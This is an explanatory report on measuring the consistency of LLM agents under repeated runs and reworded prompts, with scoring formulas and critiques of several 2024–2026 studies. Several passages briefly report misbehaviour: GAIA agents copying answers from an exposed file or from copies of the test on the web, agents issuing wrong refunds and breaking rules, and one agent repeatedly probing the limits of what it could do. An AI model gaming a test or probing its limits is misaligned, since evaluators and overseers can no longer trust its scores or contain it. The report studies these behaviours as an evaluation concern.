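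Even careful tests produce false alarms. Cho and colleagues found violations in an average of 18% of their tests on three older models. They examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. If those violations were typical, only about 11% of the tests revealed real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software they used, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

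### Scores for repeated runs

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, independently. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its chance of succeeding every time is

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 65.6%. Pass@k is the relevant figure when software can check every attempt and keep a good one. A shop that pays or refuses a customer after each run needs pass^k, because each failed run affects a customer.

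Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers and must follow a company's rules. The test scores agents by comparing the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, so an agent gets no credit for telling a customer about a refund it never issued.

In practice p is unknown. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs, unbiased estimates for that task are

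pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in five runs and k = 2, pass^k is 3/10, or 30%, and pass@k is 9/10, or 90%. Squaring the observed 60% would have given 36% for pass^k, and that shortcut is too high on average. For a set of tasks, the evaluator calculates the figure for each task and then takes the average.

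Rabanser and colleagues use a different score for repeat consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is now a task's observed success rate. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Three successes in five give (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The score is easier to interpret through the chance d that two runs disagree on success, which is 2p(1 − p). Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 2d, an agent that is right on nine runs in ten, and so disagrees with itself on 18% of pairs, scores 0.64.

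Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 97.4% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 13.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeded. An agent that proposes five different wrong refund amounts in five runs therefore scores 1. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the answers themselves, two runs at a time, and averages over all pairs. If three runs give €80 and two give €100, four of the ten pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 40%.

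### Scores for rewording

The prompt-robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues compares average accuracy before and after rewording:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded inputs / accuracy on original inputs, capped at 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 76% when the input is reworded has a ratio of 0.95. But changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out, so an agent with 80% accuracy in both wordings has a ratio of 1 even if it changes its decision on 40% of claims. Agent B would also have a ratio of about 1, because it is equally erratic whatever the wording.

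A smaller problem is that the cap can lower an agent's average score even when wording has no effect on the agent. Suppose the uncapped ratio comes out by chance at 0.95 in half of all tests and 1.05 in the other half. The cap turns 1.05 into 1, so the average score is 0.975 instead of 1.

Zhang and Guo count changed answers directly:

inconsistency rate = reworded inputs with a different final answer / all reworded inputs

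If the decision changes on 28 of 100 reworded claims, the change rate is 28%. This measure needs no answer key and counts changes in both directions, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. It also depends heavily on the original run. If an agent gives an unusual answer to the original question and its normal answer to five rewordings, the evaluator records five changes, although only the original answer was unusual.

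The share of questions on which every wording gets the same answer depends on how many wordings are tested. Suppose an agent gives its usual answer 95% of the time, independently for each wording, and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Its answers all match on 90.5% of questions with two wordings, but on only 73.5% with six. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that this share fell steadily with more paraphrases, and interpreted the fall as a sign of growing confusion. But adding a wording can never raise the share, and repeating the original question would also lower it if the model's answers vary by chance.

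Where an answer earns a score rather than a simple right or wrong, de Zarzà and colleagues calculate the score change:

Δ = score on the reworded problem − score on the original

The mean absolute change averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs. For changes of +0.10, −0.10 and 0 on three problems, it is 0.067, while the ordinary average is zero, which would suggest perfect stability. The stability rate is the share of cases in which the change (Δ) is smaller than 0.05 in either direction. Here it is one in three, but a cut-off just above 0.10 would make it three in three.

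Their overall mean absolute change also includes a rewording that contrasts the problem with an alternative scenario. They include it as a stress test and acknowledge that it does not strictly preserve meaning, so their average measures something slightly broader than semantic invariance.

### Comparing decisions, text and steps

That study scores the agent's whole solution by its similarity to a reference solution. A program calculates the similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers. A correct solution may lose points because its explanation is unusual, and a solution that follows the expected steps but ends with the wrong number may lose very few. The score therefore measures how much the written solution changed, which is at best a rough guide to how often the conclusion changed.

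Rewording an instruction can greatly change the text of a model's reply while barely changing its decision. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a standard data format that other software can read. With the original instructions, 95% of replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model contained usable JSON. With one paraphrase, only 15% did, yet the model's choice of category stayed largely the same. Comparing only the raw replies would have made its judgments look much less stable than they were. Format failures still matter because software can't carry out a decision it can't read, so evaluators should report them separately from changes in the decision.

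Evaluators can also compare trajectories, the full sequences of an agent's thoughts, tool calls and observations in each run. Rabanser and colleagues compare both the mix of actions and their order. Suppose the refund agent looks up the purchase, reads the policy and pays on one run, but reads the policy first on another. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

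That low score is not a concern if both runs end in the same correct payment. Raj and colleagues suggest giving more weight to differences near the end of a run, because an agent may reasonably explore at first but should have settled by the time it acts. Zhang and Guo instead count how many steps in a row fail to match the original run after the first difference, which distinguishes a brief difference from a lasting one.

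### Separating rewording from chance

An inconsistency rate means little without a noise floor, which is the inconsistency found when identical prompts are repeated. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measures this floor for product recommendations by running 50 prompts 30 times in each of four model set-ups, for 6,000 runs in all. The researchers mixed the runs of different set-ups over a single day so that a temporary fault at one provider would not distort the results for one set-up. However, they repeated different prompts from the ones they paraphrased, so the floor would be too low if the repeated prompts were easier. Repeating the prompts that are paraphrased avoids this problem.

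De Zarzà and colleagues include an unchanged copy of each problem as a baseline, but they do not subtract it when they calculate the mean absolute change. They ran each version once, with sampling on, so part of that figure is due to chance.

A cleaner comparison uses several runs of each version. Let W₀ be the share of pairs of original runs that disagree, W₁ the same share for reworded runs, and B the share of disagreements when one run comes from each version. Then

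excess disagreement = B − (W₀ + W₁)/2

Suppose an agent approves a claim 90% of the time in one wording and 60% in another. Two runs with different wordings disagree 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time (B). Two runs with the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the first wording (W₀) and 48% for the second (W₁), an average of 33%. The excess of B over this average is 9 percentage points, so most of the disagreement would exist without any effect of wording.

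With only two possible decisions, the excess equals the square of the difference between the two approval rates, here 0.3² = 0.09. Squaring makes a serious effect look small, so evaluators should also report the 30-point difference. Raj and colleagues apply the same comparison to trajectories, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. When only a yes-or-no decision is compared, the square of this statistic is twice the excess. Their separate test of final outputs pools original and reworded runs, so it can detect that an agent is inconsistent but not whether the rewording caused it.

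### Too few runs, too few cases

With few runs, outcome consistency comes out too high. Let p be the true success rate on a task and p̂ the rate observed in K runs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and the variance of 2p̂ − 1 is 4p(1 − p)/K. Therefore

average observed score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

At p = 0.6 and K = 5, the extra term is 0.96/5, or about 0.19. Agent B's true score is 0.04, but five runs per task would give it about 0.23. An agent that decides by tossing a coin would score 0.20 instead of 0.

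The inflation is largest for the least stable agents, so it also makes agents look more alike. With five runs per task, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, it shrinks the expected gap between any two agents by a fifth. A simple correction removes the inflation:

corrected score = (K × observed score − 1) / (K − 1)

For an average of 0.232, this correction gives (1.16 − 1)/4 = 0.04, which is the correct value. A single task can get a negative corrected score, but the average over many tasks is right.

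Extra runs can't make up for having too few tasks. Rabanser and colleagues dropped the *τ-bench* airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors, which left 26, so each task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of the average. Running each task five times gives 130 runs, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so they provide less evidence than 130 independent runs would.

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) resamples whole tasks to estimate how far a result might move with a different selection of tasks. A computer draws tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps all the runs of each task it draws, recalculates the result, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these results gives the estimated range.

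### A small data set from start to finish

Suppose the online shop picks ten valid refund claims, all of which should be approved, and writes each in a formal and a terse wording. It checks that the two versions contain the same relevant facts, then runs its agent five times on each version.

| Claim | Approvals, formal wording | Approvals, terse wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 of 5 each | 5 of 5 each |
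| 5 and 6 | 4 of 5 each | 5 of 5 each |
| 7 and 8 | 5 of 5 each | 4 of 5 each |
| 9 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

**Accuracy.** The agent approves in 43 of 50 runs (86%) with each wording. The prompt-robustness ratio is therefore 1, and anyone who looked only at this ratio would conclude that wording makes no difference.

The noise floor is 8% in both wordings. In the formal wording, the agent contradicts itself only on claims 5 and 6. Four approvals and one refusal make ten pairs of runs, four of which disagree, so the average over ten claims is (0.4 + 0.4)/10 = 8%. In the terse wording, claims 7 and 8 produce the same rate. Observed outcome consistency is 0.87 in each wording, and the correction lowers it to 0.84.

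**Disagreement between wordings.** Each claim has 25 ways to pair a formal run with a terse one. Five of the 25 pairs (20%) disagree for each of claims 5 to 8, and all 25 disagree for claims 9 and 10. The average across the ten claims is (4 × 0.2 + 2 × 1)/10 = 28%. If the shop had run each version only once, it should have expected this rate of inconsistency, and it might have blamed all of it on the wording.

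Subtracting the noise floor leaves 28 − 8 = 20 percentage points of disagreement due to rewording, all from claims 9 and 10. An agent that approved each claim with 83% probability in either wording would also give different decisions across wordings about 28% of the time, but all of that disagreement would be noise. The shop could improve that agent's decisions by taking a majority vote over several runs. Voting would not help with claims 9 and 10, because every run in one of the wordings gives the wrong decision.

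Chance is unlikely to explain the results for those two claims. If wording made no difference to claim 9, its five approvals could fall among the ten runs in 252 equally likely ways, and only two of these (0.8%) put all five under one wording. Claim 10 shows the same pattern. Claims 5 to 8 provide no evidence that wording matters, because a single refusal in ten runs has to fall under one wording or the other.

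The shop still can't say that terseness is the cause. Results were worse with the terse version of claim 9 and better with the terse version of claim 10, but each claim had only one terse version, so a particular word may be responsible. Testing several terse versions of both claims would help to show whether the cause is terseness or a particular word.

The shop also doesn't know how common such claims are. Resampling the ten claims, with all the runs for each claim kept together, gives a range of 0 to 50 percentage points for the excess. The bottom of that range is too optimistic, because the wording almost certainly affected the results for two claims, but the width is realistic for such a small sample. Running the same ten claims fifty times each would barely narrow the range, so the shop should spend its remaining budget on more claims.

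## Do agents change their conclusions when a problem is reworded?

Rewording a problem changes some answers in almost every test, but the reported size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers write the rewordings and score the answers. When they do both carefully, average accuracy changes little, though a noticeable minority of individual answers still change. Most of the evidence comes from models answering single questions, and much less comes from agents that use tools or take actions.

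### Nineteen problems in eight versions

To test semantic invariance directly, de Zarzà and colleagues took 19 problems from fields such as physics, chemistry and economics. Five were easy, ten were of medium difficulty and four were hard. They gave each problem to seven open models in eight versions:

- the original, unchanged
- a paraphrase
- the same facts in a different order
- a longer version with added explanation
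- a shorter version
- the problem framed as an academic exercise
- the problem framed as a business task
- a "contrastive" version, which adds a comparison with a different scenario or a common mistake

Each model answered each version once, at temperature 0.7, so chance accounts for part of any change. The paper calls the models agents, but each answer was a single reply, produced without tools, so the results apply more to models than to agents in the sense used here.

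The scores below compare each reply's text with a reference solution, and the stability rate counts a change of less than 0.05 as stable.

| Model | Average similarity to reference | Mean absolute change | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
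| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |

The academic and business framings made almost no difference for most models. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score by 0.171 and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.270. Only the contrastive version lowered every model's average, by 0.088 to 0.449.

### Problems with the scores

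The score compares text, so a stability rate of 27.0% does not mean that gpt-oss-20b changed its conclusion 73% of the time. The paper does not report how many final answers were right or how many changed.

The limit on reply length may also have distorted the results. De Zarzà and colleagues stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models often reason at length before they answer. A reply that is cut off may contain no answer, and how much of the solution it includes will vary from run to run. These three models had the lowest similarity scores. Cut-off replies could explain this, but so could weak solutions, and De Zarzà and colleagues do not report how many replies reached the limit.

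The mean absolute change is an average over seven kinds of rewording. One of these, the contrastive version, does not strictly preserve meaning, and it inflates the average. For gpt-oss-120b, it contributes at least 0.449/7 = 0.064 of the 0.143. Without it, that model's average over the other six would be at most 0.092.

The stability rates seem to include the unchanged problems. All seven percentages match whole numbers out of 152, the total for eight versions of each of 19 problems. For example, 79.6% is 121 out of 152. If every unchanged problem counted as stable, the rate for the other seven versions would be 76.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 16.5% for gpt-oss-20b.

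### Are the smaller models steadier?

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile than smaller ones of the same family. By stability rate, this holds only for the two Qwen3 models. The larger Hermes model was steadier than the smaller one (67.1% against 50.7%), as was the larger gpt-oss model (64.5% against 27.0%). The smaller Hermes model did have a lower mean absolute change, apparently because the larger one changed less often but by more when it did.

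The paper's significance tests do not support the claim either. Ten of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly, but in all ten the models came from different families. The paper gives a p-value of 0.160 for the Hermes pair, so a difference this large would turn up fairly often by chance. With 21 comparisons, some differences will also look significant by chance, and a standard correction for this would leave only two clear ones, those between Qwen3-30B-A3B and each gpt-oss model.

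The study is therefore good evidence that models differ in how much their written solutions vary, but it provides little evidence about whether size causes the difference.

### Paraphrases compared with layout changes

Zhang and Guo looked at final answers instead of similarity to a reference. They tested ten models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require facts from several documents. Each model worked in two scaffolds. In one, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the other, called ReAct, it alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. They tested these 60 combinations plus eight more that varied the model writing the paraphrases, for a total of 68.

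In each combination, the researchers reworded questions by paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms. They also changed the presentation by reordering the text, reformatting it or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Among changes of similar size, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes did. They changed it more often in 64 of the 68 combinations.

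Subtracting one rate from the other is a strength of this design because it largely cancels out chance variation, which should affect both kinds of change about equally. But several details suggest that the true gap is smaller than the measured one.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked them. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes, so if the small model accidentally changed the meaning of a problem, that would widen the gap. The choice of paraphrasing model seemed to matter. Across eight combinations, the gaps found with the 3B model's paraphrases correlated at 0.79 with those from a larger Qwen model, but at only 0.34 with those from another company's model.

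The gap was also much larger for Qwen models than for others. It averaged 11.10 points in the 48 combinations without Qwen models, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 combinations with them.

A second model re-judged 1,486 decisions and agreed only moderately with the first judge (0.50 after correcting for chance). Based on the second model's judgments, the gap was positive in only 20 of the 36 combinations it covered.

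Before looking at results for an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear where a capable model faces manageable tasks. The gap had averaged 13.0 points across 12 earlier combinations of this kind. Across the new model's four combinations, it averaged 1.08 points and was positive in three. The paper's pooled average for all 16 is 10.0 points, but nearly all of that comes from the earlier combinations.

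The earlier figures are also hard to reconcile with the main result. The gap was positive in only 14 of the 28 earlier combinations used for this comparison, but in 64 of the full 68.

### Same first action, different reasoning

Zhang and Guo also recorded the steps of 1,800 runs by the new model. After a paraphrase, the first action was usually the same as in the original run, but from step 2 the model's written thoughts became less similar to the original ones. Similarity fell more after a paraphrase than after a presentation change, by 5.6 points at step 2, 9.3 at step 3 and 8.8 at step 4. The stretch of steps that no longer matched the original run was also 0.17 steps longer after a paraphrase. The researchers call this "stealth divergence", because someone who watched only the first action would miss it.

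In the refund example, the agent might look up the order first whichever message it received, but then reason differently about whether the customer caused the fault. A shop that monitored only the lookup would not notice the difference.

It is less clear that the drift affects conclusions, because the researchers measured it on the one model whose final answers showed almost no gap. Models also tend to repeat the words of a question as they reason, so a paraphrased question will lead to differently worded thoughts even if the reasoning is the same. This is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drift.

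Among the original ten models, in runs that ended with a changed answer, the mismatch lasted 0.38 steps longer after paraphrases on school arithmetic, the only statistically significant difference. The difference was close to zero on competition mathematics and went slightly the other way on the questions about several documents.

### Does it matter what is being counted?

An agent's result can also depend on content that should make no difference. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) introduced a test called WhatCounts, in which a model counts the items in a list. The items are addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols, and the longest lists have about 650 items. The lists are not rewordings of each other, but a model that can count should count cities as accurately as chemicals.

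OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on the easiest type of question than on the hardest. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The paper's headline finding that accuracy varies by more than 40% therefore holds for only one of the four models. Each type had only 80 questions, so chance alone would produce an average gap of up to about 14 points between the best and worst of six equally difficult types. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could be noise, but the gap for o3 almost certainly is not.

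Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the gap to the meaning of the items, but item length may also contribute. In their lists, a chemical name averages 41 tokens and a city name 3. When they matched the lists by number of tokens instead of number of items, gaps above 25 points remained in all four models. But a list of cities then has about twelve times as many items as a list of chemicals, so a difference in accuracy is to be expected.

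As a better control, the researchers scrambled the tokens inside each item, which destroys the meaning but keeps the length. When they also told the models which symbol separated the items, scrambling made no big difference, which suggests that meaning is not the main cause. Length cannot be the whole explanation either, because the models did surprisingly poorly on short symbols and well on longer phone numbers.

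The researchers then turned three of the models into agents that could run Python code. Accuracy rose, but the gap between types of item widened, even though a one-line program can count any list exactly. Length may again have been the problem, because the agent had to write out the whole list as well as the count. A list of 600 chemical names takes about 25,000 tokens, and Kimi K2's limit was 16,000. Whatever the cause, a company that plans to use an agent to count chemicals should test it on that task.

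### Business tasks

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four office tasks: summarizing support cases, summarizing chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from requests. They built the tasks from 420 mostly IT-related problems, such as a blocked file transfer.

They also gave each model the identical prompt twice, which provides a noise floor. A judging model, GPT-4.1, decided whether the content of two replies differed. If it did, they compared the quality of the two replies. Their robustness score subtracts from 100 the percentage of cases in which both content and quality changed, so the score converts easily into a rate of change:

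| What changed in the prompt | Replies that changed in content and quality | Points above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7% | – |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or phrasing | 14.5% | 8.8 |
| Required output format | 16.0% | 10.3 |
| Input in one language, reply in another | 17.9% | 12.3 |
| Whole task in another language | 20.8% | 15.1 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 23.7% | 18.0 |

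The row for spelling, punctuation, tone and phrasing is closest to how customers reword requests. Translations and new output formats change the task, so they test invariance less well. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of up to 40 points, comes from a small Llama model working across languages.

The models also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. For GPT-5.2, the steadiest overall, changes in spelling, tone and phrasing added only 2.6 points to the noise floor. A change in quality counts whether the reply got better or worse, so these rates measure inconsistency, not harm.

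### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

A rigid scoring program can make a stable model look unstable. If the program accepts only "B" and the model writes "the second option", the program marks a correct answer wrong. A rewording that changes only how the model phrases its answer will then seem to change the answer itself.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring methods explain much of the sensitivity to rewording reported in earlier research. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for the instructions and answer format. The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability and ignores the model's written reply. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard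 deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the full replies matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

On the same questions, the rankings of four open models also became steadier across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. For mathematics problems, where the scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little under either method. This supports the view that crude scoring programs were at fault.

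Maiti and Chowdhury similarly found that paraphrased instructions broke the required output format but left most of the models' choices unchanged. The objection also applies to the similarity scores reported by de Zarzà and colleagues.

### What remains after better scoring

The objection shows that average accuracy is much steadier than older studies suggested, but not that individual answers are. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. For a set of very difficult science questions, the share was 48%.

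These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because a single odd result among twelve is enough to count. The paper also reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 across templates, which implies that two templates picked at random gave different marks on at most about 9% of questions, or about 16% for the difficult science set. Those rates are still high for a decision about one person. The templates changed only the instructions and the answer format, while customers and patients also describe their cases differently.

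Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, graded free-form factual answers by meaning, and treated equivalent numbers as the same, so the objection largely doesn't apply to their results. In up to 47% of their sets of equivalent questions, the model's answers fell into at least two categories or gave different numbers. Average accuracy can hide these changes. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when the most common result across all wordings replaced the result for the original wording, yet the two results differed on 21.8% of questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which matter less than differences between right and wrong answers.

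Scoring errors also explain few of the failures that Kelly and colleagues found in current models on simple questions. When a model from another company reviewed the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

Maiti and Chowdhury's news-sorting experiment estimated the effect of rewording while accounting for formatting errors and chance. They extracted the model's choice of category even when the output was malformed, and they ran the original instructions three times. Mistral 7B chose different categories for 3% to 5% of articles between two runs with identical instructions, and for 7% to 9% when the instructions were paraphrased. Rewording therefore had a real effect on this easy task, but only of a few percentage points.

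### Opinions and choices without a right answer

Models can also give steady answers to opinion questions. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 such questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". The steadiest models gave their most common answer about 90% of the time. Some of the remaining changes may have been reasonable. For example, one question was whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases was whether students should have a right to attend university without paying. A person could answer yes to the first and no to the second, because they might support free higher education as a policy without considering it a right.

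*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording practical dilemmas had no statistically reliable effect on how often any of the four models tested put a living subject first. In one dilemma, a dog and a watercolour painting are both out in the rain, and the model has to choose which to move under cover first. The test used 262 paraphrases that had passed checks for equivalence. As with average accuracy, an unchanged overall rate can hide changes in opposite directions.

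On questions about values, rewording seems to affect people more than it affects many models. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, people gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so 100% of the time.

### Agents that choose their own actions

Researchers have studied rewording mainly in single-turn tasks such as question answering, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. Rewording can affect an agent in more ways, because an agent also decides what to do next and when to stop.

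*Read and Ignore* (2026) offers some evidence from self-directed agents in public-service settings such as healthcare and education. Each model behaved in broadly the same way under every rewording of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B kept producing documents and did not stop on its own, while Qwen2.5-7B mostly reread files and wrote nothing.

The rates, however, changed a great deal. The share of runs in which the Llama model produced a document ranged from 30% to 100% across settings and wordings. In the education setting, the Qwen model output a statement that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another. With the original wording, one model made about three attempts per run to probe the boundaries of what it could do, but it made almost none after a rewording. A safety test that used only the reworded prompt would have missed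 almost all of this probing. These are small, older models, so the exact rates may not carry over to current agents.

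## Are newer and larger models more stable?

Newer agents contradict themselves less often and lose less accuracy when someone rewords a task. But most of the gain in consistency would follow from their higher accuracy alone, and there is little good evidence that model size itself matters. The main evidence on agents comes from Princeton's experiment, whose newest model dates from May 2026. Google DeepMind's test of simple questions covers some later models but doesn't give them tools.

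### Fifteen models, two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from March 2024, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that can require web searches, files or code, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. In the airline part of *τ-bench*, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer.

The researchers planned to run each task five times unchanged and then in five rewordings, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They also simulated technical faults, such as timeouts and server errors, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

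Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in customer service tasks, which have a fixed set of tools, than in open-ended web research.

They used one scaffold for each set of tasks, so the results may not hold for other scaffolds. The GAIA scaffold also had loopholes at first. According to the project's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and many went straight to copies of the test on the web. An agent that copies the answer will look both accurate and stable. The team closed these loopholes for the final version and corrected its consistency formula, which had given a score of zero to every task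 with mixed results. Consistency figures from the earlier preprint are therefore too low.

### From one generation to the next

The table compares some models with their successors. The Gemini scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the OpenAI scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Outcome consistency is 1 if, on each task, an agent either always succeeds or always fails. The last column is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals.

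| Models and tasks | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.84 |
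| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 1.00 |

Both measures of stability rose in all five comparisons. But on GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a combined consistency score of 0.84 on *τ-bench* but only 0.61 on GAIA. This score also covers the agent's steps and costs.

Higher accuracy explains most of the rise in outcome consistency. An agent that is usually right has less room to contradict itself, so the lowest consistency score it can get depends on its accuracy:

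lowest possible score = (2 × accuracy − 1)²

The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.36 at 80%. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 73% of the way from its minimum to a perfect score, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was 76% of the way from its own, higher minimum. On this adjusted scale, the other three Google comparisons rose by 4 to 6 percentage points, while the figure for OpenAI's models fell from 79% to 74%. Customers still benefit when an agent contradicts itself less, whatever the reason, but these figures provide little evidence that developers have made models steadier except by making them more accurate.

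Newer models don't necessarily work more consistently, either. All 15 agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. In three of the four Google comparisons, the order varied more with the newer model than with the older one, though such variation can be harmless, as noted earlier.

Newer models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. The most common violation on *τ-bench* was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

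### How much can 26 tasks show?

The *τ-bench* figures are fragile because they come from only 26 tasks. The published scores also appear to come from three runs per task, although the paper reports five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) gives that percentage. The other *τ-bench* accuracies in the table also fit 78 attempts, and most don't fit 130.

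If there were three runs, the consistency scores mean that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. The apparent improvement is a single task, which could easily be due to chance.

GAIA's 165 tasks give firmer results, but the two task sets together still cover only a small part of what agents do. The researchers acknowledge that running models without sampling wherever possible may also have made them look steadier than they are in normal use.

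### Why the overall score rises slowly

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across the 15 agents, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Some of this contrast comes from how the score is built, so it is weaker evidence that reliability lags behind ability than it first appears.

Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and it had little room to improve because even the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 on it.

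Predictability had much more room to vary, but it partly measures accuracy. The score compares an agent's stated confidence with whether it succeeded, and an agent that always claims to be 100% certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. On *τ-bench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 80.8% and scored 0.82, only slightly above the 0.808 it would have got by always claiming certainty. Differences in predictability account for about three-quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the highest- and lowest-scoring agents.

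The same problem affects one of the paper's more encouraging findings, that newer models are better calibrated. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.81 for calibration on *τ-bench*, against 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each score is within 0.01 of that model's accuracy. The newer model seems to have been about as overconfident as the old one, but right more often. GPT-5.5 is better evidence of progress, because its calibration score of 0.89 is well above its accuracy.

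For a shop that wants to send doubtful refund claims to a clerk, the more useful measure is discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On *τ-bench*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 0.52. On GAIA, the Flash models' score fell from 0.77 to 0.57. When a model scores this low, sending its least confident answers to a clerk would catch few of its mistakes.

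### Technical faults and rewordings

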